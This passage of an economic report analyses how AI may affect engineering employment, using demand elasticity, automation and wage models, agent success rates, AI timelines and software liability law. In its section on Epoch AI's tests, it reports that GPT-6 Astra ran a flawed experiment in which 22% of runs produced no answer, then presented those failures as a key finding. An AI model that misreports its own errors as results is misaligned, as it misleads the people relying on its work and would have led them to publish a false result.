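| 1 million | $10 million | 83% | 1.2 |
| 10 million | $100 million | 33% | 3 |
| 100 million | $1 billion | 5% | 21 |

The calculation treats the design cost as engineers' pay and assumes that better engineering can't reduce the manufacturing cost. The elasticity refers to the number of new designs, because making more copies of an existing chip takes hardly any extra design work.

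An elasticity of 21 is far too high to be plausible, so cheaper engineering is unlikely to create jobs by lowering the price of mass-market products. It could create jobs in specialised products with small markets, such as a chip for one type of medical scanner. Companies that make mass-market products may instead spend the saving on a better design. If engineers are 5% of a product's cost, cutting a fifth of them saves only 1%, and a faster chip could easily be worth more.

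### Separating the AI boom from AI's effect on productivity

AI may let each hardware engineer do more, but it has also created enormous demand for the chips, power equipment and cooling systems that they design. Suppose a company has 100 engineers, AI raises their productivity by 25%, and this demand increases the number of projects by 50%. The company then needs 120 engineers, so its headcount grows even though each project needs fewer of them. If the number of projects returned to its earlier level, the company would need only 80.

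The boom could end even if no data centres close, because design work depends largely on how much companies are building. A power company that connects ten new data centres every year needs roughly the same number of engineers for that work each year. If it stops after connecting 50, those 50 keep using electricity, but most of the work of designing connections is over.

Crane and Soto's method of comparing an occupation with its industries could help separate the effect of the boom from that of productivity gains. The boom should raise employment across an industry, while a productivity gain among engineers should reduce their share of its jobs. But a construction boom may also raise engineers' share, and so hide part of the productivity effect, because a power company that is building needs more designers for each meter reader or customer service worker.

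The household survey is also too small to do this well for chip designers. In Crane and Soto's data, computer hardware engineers make up 0.057% of US workers, so each month's sample includes very few of them. Payroll records would work better.

A comparison within one occupation would avoid some of these problems. Mechanical engineers who design data-centre cooling benefit from the boom, while those who design washing machines mostly don't, but both can use the same AI tools. If the number of washing-machine engineers fell at companies that adopted the tools early and held steady at companies that didn't, the boom couldn't explain the difference. The Bureau's new classification of occupations by AI exposure, which TechInformed describes, could also help researchers compare more and less exposed engineers in the same industry.

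The most direct evidence would be the number of engineers per finished design, adjusted for complexity. If companies completed more designs with fewer engineers on each, both effects would be visible. Siemens' surveys come closest to measuring this, but Siemens changed how it recruited respondents in 2024, just as AI tools became useful, so results from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

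The data so far fit the boom better than a large productivity effect. Pay rose most for electrical and hardware engineers, whose work is most closely tied to the boom. Mechanical engineers' pay lagged, but one year of pay data isn't enough to establish why. Raymond and Dillon found no clear change in the hiring of design engineers at firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, but these engineers do so little coding that the result is weak evidence about the effect of AI tools made for hardware.

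### Forecasts of a chip labour shortage

For years, the US chip industry has predicted a severe shortage of workers. In 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that 67,000 jobs would be unfilled by 2030. *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall* (Morales, 2026) reports a newer forecast of up to 157,000 by the same year. Both totals include technicians as well as engineers.

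It is too early to say whether either forecast is right, but there was little sign of a severe shortage of hardware engineers up to May 2025. Their average pay had risen 32% in six years, barely more than the 30% for all workers, and their number had probably fallen since 2023. Intel, one of the largest employers of chip engineers, announced about 15,000 job cuts in 2024 and more in 2025.

The market may have tightened since. *Hardware engineer shortage a national issue* (Globes, 2026) covers a report that a lack of hardware engineers is holding back Israel's technology industry, where workers are leaving Intel for Nvidia. *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of US data-centre technician jobs had been advertised for more than a month. But technicians install and repair equipment, so a shortage of them doesn't mean that engineers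 are scarce too.

Employers could also reduce the shortages that forecasts like these predict. Morales reports that only 3% of US engineering graduates go into chipmaking. Companies could double the number of recruits by attracting another 3%, either by raising pay or by training engineers from related fields. AI could also shrink a shortage without any new recruits if it makes chip engineers more productive.

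## What happens if AI can do nearly all of the work?

Cheaper software creates jobs for engineers only while each extra program still needs some of their time. Even if each program needs very little, enough growth in output can in principle keep all engineers employed.

Suppose a program involves ten equal tasks, and engineers charge $1,000 for each. AI then learns the tasks one by one and does each for $100. To keep all its engineers busy, a company has to produce 11% more programs when the number of human tasks falls from ten to nine, and twice as many when it falls from two to one. Once AI can do the last task, no increase in output will keep the engineers busy. The table shows an industry that starts with 100 engineers, assuming that prices equal costs and that the elasticity of demand is 2, which is high enough to favour job growth.

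| Human tasks left | Output needed to keep 100 engineers | Price of a program | Output sold | Engineers employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1× | $10,000 | 1× | 100 |
| 5 | 2× | $5,500 | 3.3× | 165 |
| 2 | 5× | $2,800 | 12.8× | 255 |
| 1 | 10× | $1,900 | 27.7× | 277 |
| A tenth of one task | 100× | $1,090 | 84× | 84 |
| None | No amount is enough | $1,000 | 100× | 0 |

Employment nearly triples and then falls to zero, while output rises throughout. When one human task is left, AI accounts for $900 of a program's $1,900 price. Each further cut in engineers' time then lowers the price by less, so sales grow more slowly than hours per program fall.

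If AI were free and the elasticity stayed at 2, the number of engineers would keep growing until AI took over the last piece of work. But chips and electricity cost money, and demand probably becomes less elastic as prices fall, so the number of engineers would peak earlier. Growth in engineering jobs is therefore poor evidence about what happens when AI can do nearly all of the work.

### Weak links

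The economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that economic growth will speed up only slowly even if machines take over most tasks, because output still depends on the ones people do. This result depends on assuming that plenty of one kind of work can't easily make up for a shortage of another, as in the bottleneck formula, and that people keep some of the tasks.

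Under these assumptions, the people who do the remaining tasks can become very well paid, but they may not be engineers. A hospital that can get any program it wants within a day still needs its doctors to agree on how the program should work. The doctors' time is then the limiting factor, and the hospital has no reason to pay engineers more.

Weak links elsewhere in the economy can also limit the demand for software. Suppose software makes up 2% of an economy's output, and the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is 0.5. By the bottleneck formula, an unlimited supply of software would multiply total output by only 1 ÷ 0.98, an increase of about 2%. The calculation leaves out new uses that would make software a more important part of the economy.

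### If no task has to stay human

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) analyses an economy in which AI can do every kind of work. It assumes that people know how to reproduce any valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which Restrepo's July 2025 draft called accessory work, can stay fixed while everything else grows. Possible examples are hospitality and live performance.

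Restrepo concludes that AI will eventually do all of the essential work. Suppose that only people ran power grids and their number stayed the same. Companies would put more and more computing power into other tasks, where it would help less and less without extra electricity. Eventually they would gain more by using some of it to run the grid. People may keep some supplementary work that isn't worth the computing power to automate. Much of engineering is probably essential, so AI would eventually do that work too.

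In this economy, an engineer earns at most the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If a company could replace a year of an engineer's work with $60,000 of computing, it wouldn't pay the engineer more than $60,000. If the economy then became ten times as large because of extra computing power, the engineer would still earn no more than that. Labour's share of total income therefore falls towards zero.

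Workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AI. Restrepo argues that some of them could always set up a separate zone without AI and produce what they used to. Since the economy arranges work efficiently, their labor must be worth at least as much where they are. But this doesn't guarantee the pay of any one occupation, and the argument can fail if the zone has to compete with AI for land or energy.

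The transition could be gradual or sudden. If computing power is scarce, companies automate each task only when they can afford the computing power to do it, and pay adjusts slowly. If computing power is plentiful and know-how is scarce, companies automate a task as soon as AI learns it. People with skills that AI still lacks can then earn a large premium, which disappears when AI learns the last task that uses those skills. High pay for senior engineers could therefore be followed soon afterwards by a sharp fall.

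Critics might reject the first assumption, arguing that some work needs a human. Restrepo replies that enough computing could make up for the missing human touch, for example through an AI therapist that is always available and never tired. The objection is even weaker for engineering, because customers rarely care who wrote the code.

The second assumption is far from true today. Restrepo cites rough estimates that the economy's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18, so all the computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The computing estimate dates from 2023, and companies have built many data centres since. AI may also need much less computing than a brain for some tasks.

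### Why wages could collapse early

Wages can fall sharply even before AI can do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines can do harder ones over time. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes the result as a race between automation and investment. Automation lowers pay by pushing people into fewer tasks, while investment in machines raises it by making the remaining human work scarcer relative to machines.

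Suppose 100 people are split evenly across ten tasks, and machines become able to do nine of them. If companies have enough machines for those nine, everyone can move to the tenth task and may earn more, since all production depends on it. If companies have too few machines, many people must keep doing tasks that machines can also do. These people then compete with the machines on price, and so does anyone who could swap places with them.

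| Scenario | When machines can do every task | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | After 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive | After 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Never, because a long tail of hard tasks remains | Collapse, then recover |

Whether wages collapse depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, and whether they then recover depends on how many very hard tasks there are. In the baseline scenario, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year, but a worker earns only what a machine would.

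All these models describe the whole economy and assume that everyone finds work at some wage. In them, a fall in demand for engineers would therefore lower engineers' pay, and engineers would leave if other work paid better. Even in the scenario where wages recover, the remaining hard tasks may be in other occupations.

### How close are current systems?

AI agents at OpenAI still complete fewer than half of their medium-length research tasks without human help, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks unaided that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

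Between August and mid-October, AI agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Writing that code is much closer to ordinary software engineering. OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned to hand over easier tasks, the success rate would have risen even without better models, but if they began handing over harder ones, the figures understate the improvement.

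An agent that succeeds at 46% of tasks saves less than 46% of the labour, because someone has to check every attempt. Suppose a team has 100 three-hour tasks, and each attempt takes half an hour to check. The team spends 50 hours checking and 162 hours redoing the 54 failures, so it saves 29% of the original 300 hours. At a 90% success rate it would save 73%, and most of the remaining work would be checking. The real saving could be larger, since a failed attempt may still contain useful work.

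The median OpenAI researcher was willing, in a hypothetical question, to give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep using agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, agents make each person about 67% more productive. That is well above the 20% to 30% gain that seemed most plausible for professional engineers up to mid-2026, but these researchers have the newest models and unusually large budgets.

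Those budgets matter for Restrepo's argument about pay. The median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. That is about four and a half times the median US developer's pay, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. If the price of a given quality of AI keeps falling by 70% a year, as Zhang and colleagues estimated for OpenRouter, the same use would cost $180,000 after one year and $54,000 after two.

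So far, researchers have spent more instead, partly by switching to more expensive models. Many companies can't do the same. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that many tasks already aren't valuable enough to justify paying for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its staff's jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task in the November round. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

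A score of 65% doesn't mean AI can replace 65% of the labour. Hong and colleagues explain that a person would have to reject or revise every one of these results. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An employee who missed the mistake would have published a false result.

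The test somewhat understates AI's abilities because Epoch AI removes tasks that AI has mastered. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. The tasks are also mostly research and design, while the models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

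Both companies' results suggest that engineers are still far from the bottom rows of the table. But progress is fast, and AI can take over a task quite suddenly. An agent that meets 95% of the requirements may still need a person to check everything, while one that reliably meets all of them may not.

### When could AI do everything?

In May 2025, Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In a January 2026 essay, he argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because it improves faster and covers many kinds of mental work at once, so people who lose one office job may struggle to move to another. For his forecast to come true by May 2030, employment would have to fall much faster than it has so far. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed US occupations was about 11% lower than in late 2022,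 and AI probably caused only part of that decline.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI timeline on November 13, 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

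AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for Patel's change of mind. But mathematics may be unusually easy for AI to learn, because a computer can check a formal proof and give reliable feedback. Automated tests give similar feedback on code, but they can't show whether a program is what the customer needed. AI's progress in mathematics may therefore carry over better to writing code than to deciding what to build.

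The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate on November 27, 2026, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and a 20% chance that AI would improve itself so quickly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. Erdil has argued elsewhere that AI research needs computing power and experiments as well as ideas, which limits how much a huge supply of AI researchers can speed it up.

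Patel and Erdil could both be right, because Patel predicts when AI will be able to do the work, while Erdil predicts when the economy will have automated it. Even if AI could match every expert in 2030, companies would need years to build enough data centres and reorganise their work. The delay could be short in software, since a company can replace a coding agent with a better one in a day.

Bessen accepts that employment could fall if AI could produce software without any human labour, but he gives no date, so he and Amodei disagree mainly about timing. Narayanan and Kapoor question whether AI would reach that point, because they don't think greater capability alone would automate deciding and delivering. Their view would be hard to defend if companies routinely released important software that no engineer had specified or reviewed, and it proved as reliable as other software.

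If AI did replace engineers, they might have few other office jobs to move to. A widely shared blog post that Bessen quotes argues that AI able to replace software developers would become "a general substitute for cognitive work". Software alone can't do the physical parts of engineering, such as inspecting a site or testing a prototype, but Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually control machines that can.

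### Would the law keep engineers in their jobs?

In the United States, a licensed engineer has to approve the plans for a bridge, but most software needs no such approval. The national body that runs the licensing exams stopped offering one for software engineers in 2019 because so few people took it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software as a sector with "very few regulatory barriers", which they take as a sign that AI will disrupt most other professions even less. The lack of barriers also means that existing law gives most software engineers little protection.

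Companies have to pay for some of the harm their software causes. Under a European Union directive that applies from December 9, 2026, producers can be liable for damage from defective software even if nobody was careless. The company bears this cost whether a person or an AI made the mistake, so liability gives it a reason to employ engineers only if they reduce the expected cost of damage by more than they cost to employ.

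Suppose that having engineers review a new release costs $20,000, and a serious failure would cost $1 million. If review lowers the chance of failure from 4% to 1%, it saves $30,000 on average and is worth doing. If better AI lowers the chance to 1.5% without human review, and review would still lower it to 1%, review saves only $5,000 on average and the company should drop it. But if a failure would cost $50 million, that half-point reduction is worth $250,000, and the company should keep the reviewers.

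Liability is likely to protect engineers' jobs longest in fields such as aircraft, medical devices and payment systems. Elsewhere, a company that keeps reviewers only out of caution will have higher costs than competitors that don't. Insurers and large customers may still insist on human review for some years, because they have little experience of how often software made entirely by AI fails.

A law could protect jobs more directly by limiting how much work each person may oversee. Many US states limit the number of technicians that one pharmacist can supervise, so pharmacies that want more technicians need more pharmacists. A similar limit on coding agents would make the number of engineers rise with output, however capable the agents became. It would also make software more expensive and encourage companies to move development to countries without the limit, which is much easier with software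 than with a pharmacy.
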